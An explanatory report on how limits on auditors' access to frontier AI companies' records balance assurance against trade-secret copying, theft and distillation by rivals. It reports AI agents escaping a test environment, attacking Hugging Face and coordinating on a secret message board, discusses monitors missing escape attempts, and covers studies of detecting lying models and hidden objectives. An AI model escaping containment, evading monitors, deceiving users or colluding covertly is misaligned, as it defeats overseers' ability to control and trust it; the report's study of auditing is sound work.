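# Limits on auditors' access to proprietary AI records, and the risk that rivals copy what auditors see

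## What are limits on audit access, and what are they meant to prevent?

Limits on audit access are rules about what an outside auditor of an AI company may read, where and how they may read it, and what they may do with it afterwards. They exist because the companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier developers, keep much of the evidence about their conduct secret. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of such a company as third-party verification of its safety and security claims, based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". It is hard to make access both deep and secure, because the records that show whether a claim is true would often help a competitor build a rival product.

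Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely show secrets to financial auditors, prospective buyers and product-testing laboratories under controlled terms. Frontier AI developers and their auditors do not yet have an agreed standard for such access. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, from October 2026, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI worried that outside staff working inside their companies could take proprietary information to rivals.

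An auditor is any outside party that checks a developer's systems or conduct, including what OpenAI calls assessors and Anthropic calls evaluators. An embedded evaluator is an auditor whose staff work inside the developer, on its premises or systems, for a set period. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in September 2026 that every frontier developer give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The team could then check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

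### A claim to check

A developer might train AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. The agents attempt tasks repeatedly inside a closed test environment, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. A separate program, the monitor, reads what the agents do and raises an alert when one tries to get out. After training, the developer claims that its monitoring caught every escape attempt and asks an outside auditor to verify this.

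In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents left their test environment during a cybersecurity exercise and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Infobae, *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan*, 2026). In November, OpenAI agreed that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, would search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms.

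The monitor's alerts cannot settle the developer's claim, since they record only the attempts that the monitor noticed. The auditor would have to read several kinds of record:

- Logs are stored records of what a model was asked, reasoned, did and answered, including transcripts of its runs in training. The auditor needs above all the logs that raised no alert, because any missed attempt is among them.
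- Monitor alerts are the notices that the monitor issued, each with the action that set it off and what the staff did next.
- The relevant parts of the training code are the programs that run the agents and pass their actions to the monitor. They show whether an agent could act without the monitor seeing it.
- A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at one point during training. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them all can run it. With a checkpoint the auditor could put the half-trained model back into the environment and watch for attempts that the monitor overlooks.

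The list is close to what OpenAI has promised its own assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a company post that names checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems.

A claim that the monitor caught every attempt to leave is hard to check. Suppose the run left a million transcripts without an alert. If an auditor reads 3,000 of them, drawn at random, and finds no attempt, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about one in a thousand contains one. (The usual approximation for the upper bound is three divided by the number read.) Up to about 1,000 transcripts could still contain missed attempts. To do better, the auditor has to read far more transcripts, search the whole set with software, or study the code for ways around the monitor.

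Each of these steps gives auditors more access and so increases what a dishonest auditor could take, from the monitor's design to the model itself. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes the same tradeoff for audit teams that report to a company's board, where access to technical information such as logs and code gives better assurance but raises the security risk.

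### When a record is a trade secret

US and EU law define a trade secret in nearly the same way, as information that has value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Under the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021), in section 1839 of title 18, almost any business or technical information can qualify. It must have independent economic value because other people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. In 2016 Congress replaced "the public" in this test with people who could gain from the information, so the test now depends on what rivals know.

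The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) sets three conditions for information to count as a trade secret. The information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A collection can meet the first condition as a whole even if people in the field know some of its parts. This matters for logs because a rival may learn nothing from a single transcript but may learn from a million of them how the developer trains its agents.

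Showing a secret to an auditor does not by itself end its legal protection, provided the auditor has a duty to keep it secret. In *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), the US Supreme Court explained that under Ohio law, information stays secret when its holder reveals it in confidence to someone with an obligation, even an implied one, not to use or disclose it. A definition in US environmental regulations likewise lets an owner share a secret with employees and "others pledged to secrecy".

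An auditor who breaks a duty to keep a trade secret confidential or to limit its use acts unlawfully under both US law (section 1839) and EU law (Article 4 of the directive). A rival that receives the secret from the auditor is also liable if it knew, or had reason to know, how the auditor had obtained it. When the law requires an audit, recital 18 of the directive treats the auditor's acquisition of the secret as lawful, but any legal duty of confidentiality and any limit on use still apply.

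Limits on access also help a developer show that it took the reasonable steps that trade secret law requires for protection. A developer that opened its logs to an auditor without any understanding that they would be kept secret would put that protection at risk.

### Five kinds of limit

The rules fall into five kinds, according to what they govern. In the monitoring case they might run as follows.

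| Kind of limit | What it governs | What it could require in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limit | What the auditor may use the records for | The auditor may use them only to establish whether the monitoring caught every attempt to leave the environment during this run. |
| Scope limit | Which records, systems, periods and staff the auditor may reach | The auditor may reach the logs and alerts of this run, the code that connects the agents to the monitor, two checkpoints and the engineers who operate the monitor. Other runs are out of bounds. |
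| Handling limit | Where and how the auditor reads the records | The auditor works on the developer's laptops in the developer's office, may run searches and take notes, and may not copy files out. The checkpoints stay on the developer's servers. |
| Personnel limit | Who may be an auditor, and what other work that person or firm may do during the audit and after it | Only named staff take part. They do no work for a rival developer during the audit, and none on agent monitoring for a rival in the following year. |
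| Publication limit | What the auditor may report, to whom, and after whose review | The auditor publishes its conclusion and its margin of error. The developer sees the draft first and may remove details of the code, but may not change the conclusion. |

A competing-use ban is a purpose limit that expressly forbids using the records to develop a rival product. The personnel limit includes a one-year cooling-off period, a set time after an audit during which the auditor may not do specified work for a rival.

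Several of these rules resemble ones already used or under discussion. When METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, reviewed OpenAI's monitoring in the summer of 2026, their researchers had an escort and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Reuters reported talks about a rule barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

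Any limit can also weaken the audit. If the developer in the example could choose the 3,000 transcripts, the calculation above would no longer hold, because a hand-picked sample can't be used to estimate what the other 997,000 contain. The auditor needs the right to sample from the whole set, even if it reads only a small part. Limits on which staff an auditor may talk to can do similar damage. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said a company's employees "help you find your blind spots". She was criticising terms under which OpenAI decides in advance which employees some of its assessors may freely talk to.

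### Why a purpose limit is weak by itself

A purpose limit bars auditors from using a developer's records for anything except the audit, including helping a rival copy the developer's work. This doesn't hinder the audit, since an honest auditor has no other use for the records. The rule would be ideal if the developer could detect violations. The developer can log who opened which file and when, but it can't see whether an auditor who has moved to another company uses what they learned two years later when deciding how to build a monitor.

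The product of that decision may look exactly like independent work. Neither the US statute nor the EU directive forbids a rival from reaching the same idea on its own or by taking apart a product it lawfully holds, so a developer that suspects copying has to prove where the idea came from.

In the trade secret case *Kewanee*, former employees of the crystal maker Harshaw had each signed at least one agreement not to disclose its secrets, according to WIPO's copy of the judgment. They formed or later joined Bicron, a competitor founded in August 1969, which had grown a 17-inch crystal by April 1970. The trial court barred them from using or disclosing 20 of the 40 secrets that the owner claimed. An auditor would have far less time to learn than these employees had, but copying after an audit could be harder to notice than a 17-inch crystal, because a company that borrowed another's monitoring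 design would run it on its own servers, out of the owner's sight.

Memory makes the line even harder to draw. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, information that an employee has only memorised can be a trade secret if it meets the ordinary test. But Recital 14 of the EU directive excludes the experience and skills that employees gain in the normal course of their work. An auditor who has spent a month studying how agents slip past one company's monitor will be better at designing monitors afterwards, even without taking any files. People could reasonably disagree about how much of that improvement is skill and how much is the developer's secret.

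The other limits apply to things the developer can observe: which files the auditor opens, which devices leave the building, who the auditor's next client is, and what the report says. They also let the developer rely less on the purpose limit, because auditors can't misuse records they never saw.

### Three harms

People who argue for limits on access often run together three different harms.

Trade secret law addresses copying by rivals, in which an auditor, or someone the auditor tells, uses the records to build a competing product. This can happen without espionage because some auditors belong to businesses that sell their own AI services. For example, Faculty, which Anthropic has named as its first embedded evaluator, is the specialist AI arm of the consultancy Accenture, according to Reuters. Purpose limits and personnel limits address this harm most directly.

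Outsiders can steal a developer's records from an auditor even if the auditor is honest. A criminal group or a foreign intelligence service might break into the auditor's computers, or bribe one of its staff, and take records that the developer had guarded well on its own systems. Purpose limits and cooling-off periods don't prevent this, because they bind only those who agreed to them. Handling limits protect most against this kind of theft, since an auditor that holds no copies has little to steal.

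A thief may also want audit records for reasons other than building a product to sell. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a US government report, says that outside access can endanger both a developer's trade secrets and the controls that prevent misuse of its AI system. For example, a list of the behavior a monitor fails to detect would help anyone trying to get an AI agent past it.

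Information that embarrasses the developer is different from information that helps rivals or attackers. Suppose the auditor finds that the monitor missed four attempts. Publishing that number would contradict the company's claim and might lose it customers, but it would not help anyone build a model or break into one. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition* (1995), an influential summary of US law, limits trade secrets to information that a business can use in its operations and that gives it an economic advantage over others, a definition that a bare count of failures hardly fits.

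A developer could argue that an unfavourable finding is a trade secret because disclosing it would harm the developer's "business or financial interests", a phrase recital 14 of the EU directive uses to explain commercial value. That definition is broad enough to give the argument some force. However, Article 5 protects a person who discloses a secret to reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity, if that person acted to protect the general public interest. A failed monitor need not amount to wrongdoing, so this exception will not cover every awkward finding. Still, the grounds for secrecy in this field are copying and theft, not embarrassment. OpenAI has accepted this in its terms with Apollo Research, another of its assessors. Under those terms, thezvi reports, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

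A single passage in a report can cause all three harms. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what developers regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with information that bears on a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. In the example, an account of how the four attempts got past the monitor would embarrass the developer, instruct an attacker and perhaps save a rival some work. A publication limit meant to prevent copying and theft would let the developer withhold that account, at least until it had fixed the gap in the monitor, but not the fact that four attempts got past it.

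## Which records does an auditor of frontier AI need to see?

A developer and an auditor must know which records the audit needs before they can set a sensible scope limit. Researchers have proposed several scales of access to help them decide, and one group has measured how much auditors gain from each higher level.

### Access to the model

The most common scale runs from black-box to white-box access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, define the steps as follows:

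- With black-box access, an auditor can send the model queries and read its outputs. This can go well beyond what a customer gets. The developer may also provide earlier checkpoints, a version without the training to refuse harmful requests, the model's written reasoning, and a switch to turn off its safety filters.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gave to each word of a reply. It can also let the auditor fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data that the auditor chooses.
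- White-box access opens all the internals. These include the activations, which are the numbers that each layer of the model passes to the next while it works on an input.

An auditor can have white-box access without receiving a copy of the weights, because the developer can run the auditor's tests on its own servers.

"Outside-the-box" access covers records about the model, such as documentation, source code, training data and the results of internal tests, rather than the model itself. Charnock and colleagues call much of this "model information". The logs and alerts in the monitoring example are also outside-the-box records, so an auditor with complete white-box access to a model could still be unable to tell whether the monitor missed anything.

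Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three access levels:

- AL1 gives black-box access, basic information about training and internal tests, and at least 20 business days. The auditor can find obvious weaknesses and offer basic assurance.
- AL2 adds word probabilities, fine-tuning, the responses of the safety filters and a detailed account of the developer's test methods. The auditor can design tests for the particular model and estimate more reliably what it could do at worst.
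- AL3 adds the full internals, a detailed breakdown of the training data, complete internal test reports and more than 20 business days. The auditor can compare the developer's published results with the records behind them.

In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues wrote that external evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed model. External evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had little time, about a week.

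### Access to the company

An auditor can be right about one model and still give a misleading picture of the company that built it. The company may run a closely monitored public product alongside a riskier internal model that it didn't show the auditor. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) rank audits by how many such errors and how much deliberate deception the auditor can rule out.

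| Level and duration | What the auditor can reach | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API (a software interface for queries), some internal documents, key staff | Three weeks of tests produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. | Differences between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any intentional concealment |
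| AAL-2, moderate: months | Grey-box access, samples of training and testing logs, records of computing use, staff across several departments | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. | Problems outside the samples, undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high: several years | White-box access to all models, training data, detailed logs, authority to examine any system or decision | Records of computing use show no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties, tampered hardware |
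| AAL-4, very high: continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all systems, short-notice inspections, several independent audit teams | Hardware checks and logs confirm that the company kept to agreed restrictions, even if it tried to evade them. | Evasion techniques that the designers of the checks did not know |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if investment began soon. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000–$600,000 and that the top two levels would cost several million dollars a year, though they call these figures very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

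Both scales are based on expert judgement and existing practice, and both group types of access into levels. An auditor who needs one item from a high level may therefore ask for the whole level, and the developer may refuse all of it.

### Measuring what access adds

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how much each of these resources helps. Their auditors were probes, small neural networks that they trained to carry out an audit task. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could see (access), how many queries or transcripts it had (data), and how many parameters it contained (compute). They ran each combination 64 times on three tasks.

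#### Estimating a fairness gap

A fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups, for example the shares of men and women it would approve for loans. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data and used the probes to estimate each one's gap with 4 to 100 queries.

More queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points for probes with at least 10,000 parameters. Larger probes reduced it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries. Deeper access to the model reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. The gap is a property of the model's outputs, so an auditor who can see enough outputs has little to gain from seeing the internals.

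#### Detecting manipulated evidence

In the second task, the developer cheats by answering the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input, chosen so that the prediction flips while the model's confidence stays about the same. The probes had to distinguish honest responses from substituted ones for 1,500 small classifiers, with between 1 and 1,400 queries per model.

Goyal and colleagues scored this task by AUROC, the probability that a probe rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

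Probes given only the model's yes-or-no prediction stayed at about 0.50, regardless of their size or the number of queries. Adding the raw score behind the prediction raised the average by 0.08, and the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, while the layer nearest the input, which probably retains more information about the query, added 0.05. These gains bring the average to about 0.69, so the probes' results were often uncertain even with full access. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

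The value of access also depended on how carefully the developer cheated. In a variant of the experiment where the developer did not match the confidence of the two responses, the raw score alone was enough for near-perfect detection.

#### Detecting lies

The third task used four language models with public weights: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B (the numbers are billions of parameters). Each model received instructions, hidden from the probe, either to answer a true-or-false question honestly or to deceive the user. After training on 100 to 3,000 correctly labeled transcripts, the probe had to classify each reply as honest or deceptive.

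Giving the probe access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Increasing the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 added about 0.17 without access to hidden layers and about 0.06 with it. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

This result exposes a problem with bundled access. Charnock and colleagues class a view of inner activations as grey-box access, but they include it only in the AL3 package, not in AL2. An auditor looking for lies of this kind would need that one item from AL3, but not the gradients, the training data breakdown or most of the rest.

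The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on. With the most data and full access, average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one test, users stated a harmful aim and asked multiple-choice questions, and a model counted as lying if its answer differed from the one it gave under neutral conditions. The probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47 on this test, about the same as guessing.

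Whenever the probes had access to hidden layers, more transcripts made their average performance on new kinds of lies slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise the instruction to deceive. An auditor of a real model usually doesn't know what kind of deception to expect, so a high score on a familiar kind offers limited reassurance.

### When one resource can replace another

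Goyal and colleagues call two resources fungible if an auditor can give up some of one, take more of the other and do equally well. They plot curves that join all the combinations of resources with the same score. The slope of a curve shows the exchange rate between two resources. If a curve runs parallel to one resource's axis, more of that resource does not improve the audit.

Their lie detection results show how much the rate can vary. The table compares the largest probe's average AUROC for two packages that a developer might offer.

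| Model | 3,000 transcripts with word probabilities, no hidden layers | 100 transcripts with word probabilities and the hidden layer nearest the output |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.883 | 0.849 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.932 | 0.930 |
| Llama 70B | 0.915 | 0.936 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.884 | 0.983 |

For Gemma, the packages are practically equal, so a developer that wanted to keep the model's internals closed could offer auditors thirty times as many transcripts instead. For Qwen, the same substitution would make the audit considerably worse. Neither the developer nor the auditor could know how many transcripts would make up for the missing internals of a new model without testing it first. The substitution might not protect the developer's secrets either, since a large collection of transcripts can itself be a trade secret.

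Charnock and colleagues are more sceptical and write that different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable". For example, they argue that black-box queries are very unlikely to reveal a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, even if the auditor also has the full training dataset. The manipulation task supports their view, because no number of queries helped a probe that was given only predictions. Extra data can replace access only when the records the auditor already has contain some trace of what the auditor is looking for.

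Auditors have good reasons not to copy these numbers into an audit contract. The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs each. The language models were much larger, but the researchers tested them on one task with benchmark data. All the probes learned from examples with known answers, which an auditor of a real system often lacks. Goyal and colleagues also describe their scores as lower bounds, since a better method might get more from the same access. They did not vary access to weights, training data, documents or deployment logs, which are among the records developers guard most closely.

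An auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues described in 2025 provides some evidence on whether auditors need weights and training data. In such a game, researchers build a model with a flaw they know about and ask teams to find it. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the weights and training data discovered the model's hidden objective, while a team limited to API access did not. A skilled team can therefore question a model through an API and miss an objective that its makers know is there. This comparison alone can't show whether the weights or the data made the difference, and teams also differ in skill.

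### The Hugging Face investigation

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was a real test of outside investigators' access. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating how the agents had behaved. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers events from June 26 to July 13. One of the investigators writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published on Planned Obsolescence, that the work began a week before OpenAI spoke about the incident at the Black Hat security conference.

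Goyal and colleagues report that the investigators had narrow access. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions in advance, and the investigators could not query the main model involved in the attack. They could study what its agents had done, but they couldn't test explanations of why by putting the model back into a similar situation. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the report, though the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise.

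They also had limited time. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). To read them all in six eight-hour days, three people would each have had to read about eight messages a minute, with no time left for other records or interviews. A complete set of logs is of limited use to an auditor without the time or software to search it.

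METR has called for much deeper access in investigations of why AI agents misbehave. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR says investigators would need:

- the ability to run every model involved in the incident and reproduce its behaviour in similar situations
- complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened
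- interviews with staff
- the ability to run classifiers over the training data, for example to count how often similar incidents occurred during training.

METR adds that even more thorough investigations would benefit from ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see how it influenced the model's behaviour. METR also sees a use for narrower initial investigations, which could establish basic facts sooner.

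With the proposed classifiers, an auditor can use a record without reading all of it. A classifier could search the training data on the developer's servers and return only the number of matches and a few examples. The auditor would learn how common the behaviour was, and the rest of the data would stay on the servers.

### A test of necessity

For each claim being audited, a developer and an auditor can identify the records that could show it to be false. The auditor should start with the one that would be least useful to a rival or an attacker. A record that would look the same whether the claim was true or false does not help the auditor, however secret it is.

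| Claim | Record that could not show it to be false | Least revealing record that could |
|---|---|---|
| The model's average predictions for two groups differ by less than five percentage points. | The developer's description of its fairness policy | The model's answers to enough queries of the auditor's choice |
| The monitor caught every attempt to leave the test environment. | The alerts that the monitor issued | Transcripts without alerts, which the auditor samples from the whole run |
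| The company carried out no other training run above a certain size. | Logs of the run that the company disclosed | Totals of computing use across the company, without the contents of any run |
| The public is using the same model that the auditor tested. | The model's documentation | A statistical comparison of the outputs of the two models |

Brundage and colleagues include checks of the last two kinds in their higher assurance levels. An auditor can verify the claim about training runs with records that reveal little about how the company trains its models, but those records have to cover the whole company. An auditor limited to one project could not check this claim.

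The least revealing record may also be the easiest to falsify. In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer could swap one yes-or-no prediction for another without the probes detecting it. If the developer has a reason to cheat, the auditor may need a record that reveals more but is harder to fake, or a technical safeguard such as a secure enclave that can prove which code produced the result.

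The test is less useful when an auditor is investigating an open question. After the Hugging Face attack, the investigators wanted to know what the agents had done and why, and nobody could list in advance every record that might contain the answer. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors be able to adjust an audit's scope as issues emerge. A contract could allow this by giving the auditor the least revealing record first, and a right to the next least revealing if the first is inconclusive or shows signs of alteration.

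An auditor needs to see more records to check a broad claim than a narrow one. Evidence against the claim that a model has no hidden objective could be in its weights, its training data or almost any of its logs. A developer that makes this claim therefore has to show auditors far more of its records than one that claims only that a particular monitor worked during a particular run.

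## What could a rival copy from each kind of record?

The records an auditor needs range from a single sentence to more than a hundred terabytes, and the largest are often the easiest to protect. The table shows how long a dishonest auditor would need to take away a useful amount of each record if the developer allowed one megabyte of notes a day. That is a generous limit, about a million characters or more than 150,000 English words. The sizes are round figures for illustration.

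| Record | Amount a rival could use | Size | Time to export at 1 MB a day | Could a person carry it in memory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | All of them, for a model with one trillion parameters | 1 TB | About 2,700 years | No |
| Logs with reasoning, large set | 800,000 examples | 16 GB | About 44 years | No |
| Logs with reasoning, small set | 1,000 well-chosen examples | 20 MB | 20 days | Only the general approach |
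| Training environments | 20,000 tasks with their scoring rules | 200 MB | 200 days | The kinds of task and the way of scoring them |
| Source code | One million lines | 40 MB | 40 days | The design, but not the text |
| Internal evaluations | 300 questions with answers | 600 KB | Less than a day | Some of the questions |
| Training recipe | One decisive setting | A sentence | One line of notes | Yes |
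| Security documents | One weakness that the developer has not repaired | A sentence | One line of notes | Yes |

### Weights

A full copy of the weights would spare a rival the cost of training a model. The rival would need nearly all of them, because a model with large parts missing produces nonsense. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at one trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, that is a terabyte, which would take a million days, or about 2,700 years, to export at one megabyte a day. Storing each parameter in half a byte would halve the time, but it would still exceed a thousand years. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, would take longer because it has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz (2026).

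The protection comes entirely from the cap, because an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second can transfer a terabyte in a little over two hours. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rate the risk of model theft as high when an auditor can read a model's internals and medium when the auditor can only query it, though they call these ratings indicative. Their report for RUSI, a British defence think tank, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts and had Google's support.

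An auditor could take some facts about a model away in written notes. Charnock and colleagues point out that an auditor who sees word probabilities may be able to work out details of the model's size and architecture. A rival couldn't run the model from these details, but could use them to help design its own.

### Logs and distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Logs are ready-made training data for distillation because each one contains a task, the model's reasoning and its answer. The reasoning is especially useful because the student can learn the steps as well as the result.

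A student model may need very few examples. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, started with 59,000 questions and selected 1,000 for difficulty, variety and quality. They collected reasoning and answers from a Google model and used them to train an open model with 32 billion parameters. Its score on a US mathematics competition rose from 27 to 50 per cent. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53 per cent, while training on 1,000 picked at random gave only 37. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, reported similar gains from about 800 examples. They suggested that the student had already learned the mathematics in its earlier training and that the examples taught it to use that knowledge. Results like these are therefore weak evidence about abilities that the student lacks altogether.

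When the Chinese company DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it used far more data, training six smaller models on about 800,000 samples, roughly 600,000 of them reasoning examples. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word, about four characters in English). That is 5,000 tokens, or 20 kilobytes, per sample, and both log entries in the table are based on this size. On the same mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 per cent, the distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored 28.9 per cent.

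More recently, Epoch AI estimated that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude models, 25 times as many as the models distilled from R1 needed. Epoch thinks distillation could let a company approach broad frontier abilities with several times less computing power, though it calls the evidence patchy. It doubts that distillation can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power, partly because a model usually also has to learn by its own trial and error to reason across many kinds of task.

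The results from small training sets matter more for an audit. The auditor in the monitoring example read 3,000 transcripts, three times as many as Muennighoff and colleagues' student needed. At 20 kilobytes each, a thousand transcripts would fit into 20 days of the one-megabyte daily allowance, and Charnock and colleagues' lowest access level gives an auditor at least 20 business days. However, the auditor drew those transcripts at random, and in Muennighoff and colleagues' experiments, random examples made a much worse training set than selected ones. Random sampling therefore supports the audit's statistics and also makes the sample less useful to a rival. An auditor who can search the whole run for its most successful attempts could assemble a far better training set.

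### What customers can already obtain

A rival can collect a model's answers without going through an auditor. Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) that three Chinese developers had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The campaigns concentrated on coding, reasoning and the use of software tools.

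These numbers are Anthropic's own claim. The company says it traced the accounts with high confidence, using network addresses, request data and, in some cases, confirmation from industry partners. It has a commercial interest in the matter and uses the episode to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported. Lichtenberg (2026), in Fortune, treated the account as an accusation in a long-running debate about the line between fraud and standard industry practice.

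Further accusations followed:

- In September, the US National Security Agency was among the agencies behind an advisory that accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).
- Later that month OpenAI alleged that Moonshot had distilled its models on a wide scale, as reported by Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.
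- A later Anthropic report named seven developers and attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). That is about nine times the total in the February account.

Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China has publicly rejected such claims. It also describes a trade in logs of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts. EconoTimes notes that the US disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole, so the number of exchanges is a poor guide to the advantage gained.

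An auditor would supply this kind of data slowly. The 100 billion tokens that MiniMax may have obtained come to about 400 gigabytes, which would take about 1,100 years to export at a megabyte a day. But an auditor can also supply material that the developer doesn't sell, mainly raw reasoning and the outputs of unreleased models.

Developers often show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning. When OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the full text. Hurel and colleagues place raw reasoning in the second of their three access levels, while Charnock and colleagues allow for it even in black-box access. An auditor looking for deception may need the full text, which conflicts directly with the developer's interest in hiding it. However, the difference between what auditors and customers can see may be smaller than developers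 intend. According to Infobae, Anthropic says that Alibaba obtained Claude's reasoning in bulk and used it to train its own Qwen models.

A rival with access to an unreleased model can start copying it before release. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A rival with access through an auditor could have started earlier, by roughly the time between the audit and the release. If the developer never releases the model, or sells it only to selected customers, the rival may have no way to get the model's outputs except through the auditor.

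### Training environments and data

A training environment consists of tasks, the software in which a model attempts them, and a rule for scoring each attempt. A rival that distils a model still needs environments if it wants its own model to improve by trial and error. Epoch AI expects companies with little computing power will probably have to build environments and do the training themselves. Anthropic says some distillers also wanted Claude to produce tens of thousands of these tasks.

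If a task and its scoring rule take up ten kilobytes, 20,000 of them take up 200 megabytes, which an auditor taking notes at one megabyte a day would need 200 days to copy. The auditor couldn't memorise them all but could remember which kinds of task the developer trains on and how it keeps agents from cheating on the scores. For a rival with capable engineers, that knowledge may be more valuable than the tasks themselves.

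The text used in the first stage of training is much larger than the model's weights. In 2025, Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. At four bytes each, those tokens would fill 144 terabytes, while the weights of a trillion-parameter model would fill one terabyte at one byte each. A rival can collect much of this text itself from the public web. It would gain more from knowing which sources the developer left out and how the developer weighted the rest, which could fit on a page.

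Hurel and colleagues rate access to training data as a high risk for "capability reconstruction", in which someone learns enough about a developer's process to build a similar model. They give this rating because they consider methods, data pipelines and alignment techniques "the blueprint". The rating therefore covers both the data and the knowledge of how to prepare it, but an export cap can restrict only the data.

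### Internal evaluations

An internal evaluation is a test a developer uses to measure its own models, such as a set of questions with answers. Three hundred questions at two kilobytes each take up 600 kilobytes, less than a day's allowance. A rival could use them to track its own progress without having to write them. It could also learn from the results where the developer's models are strong and which abilities the developer is working on.

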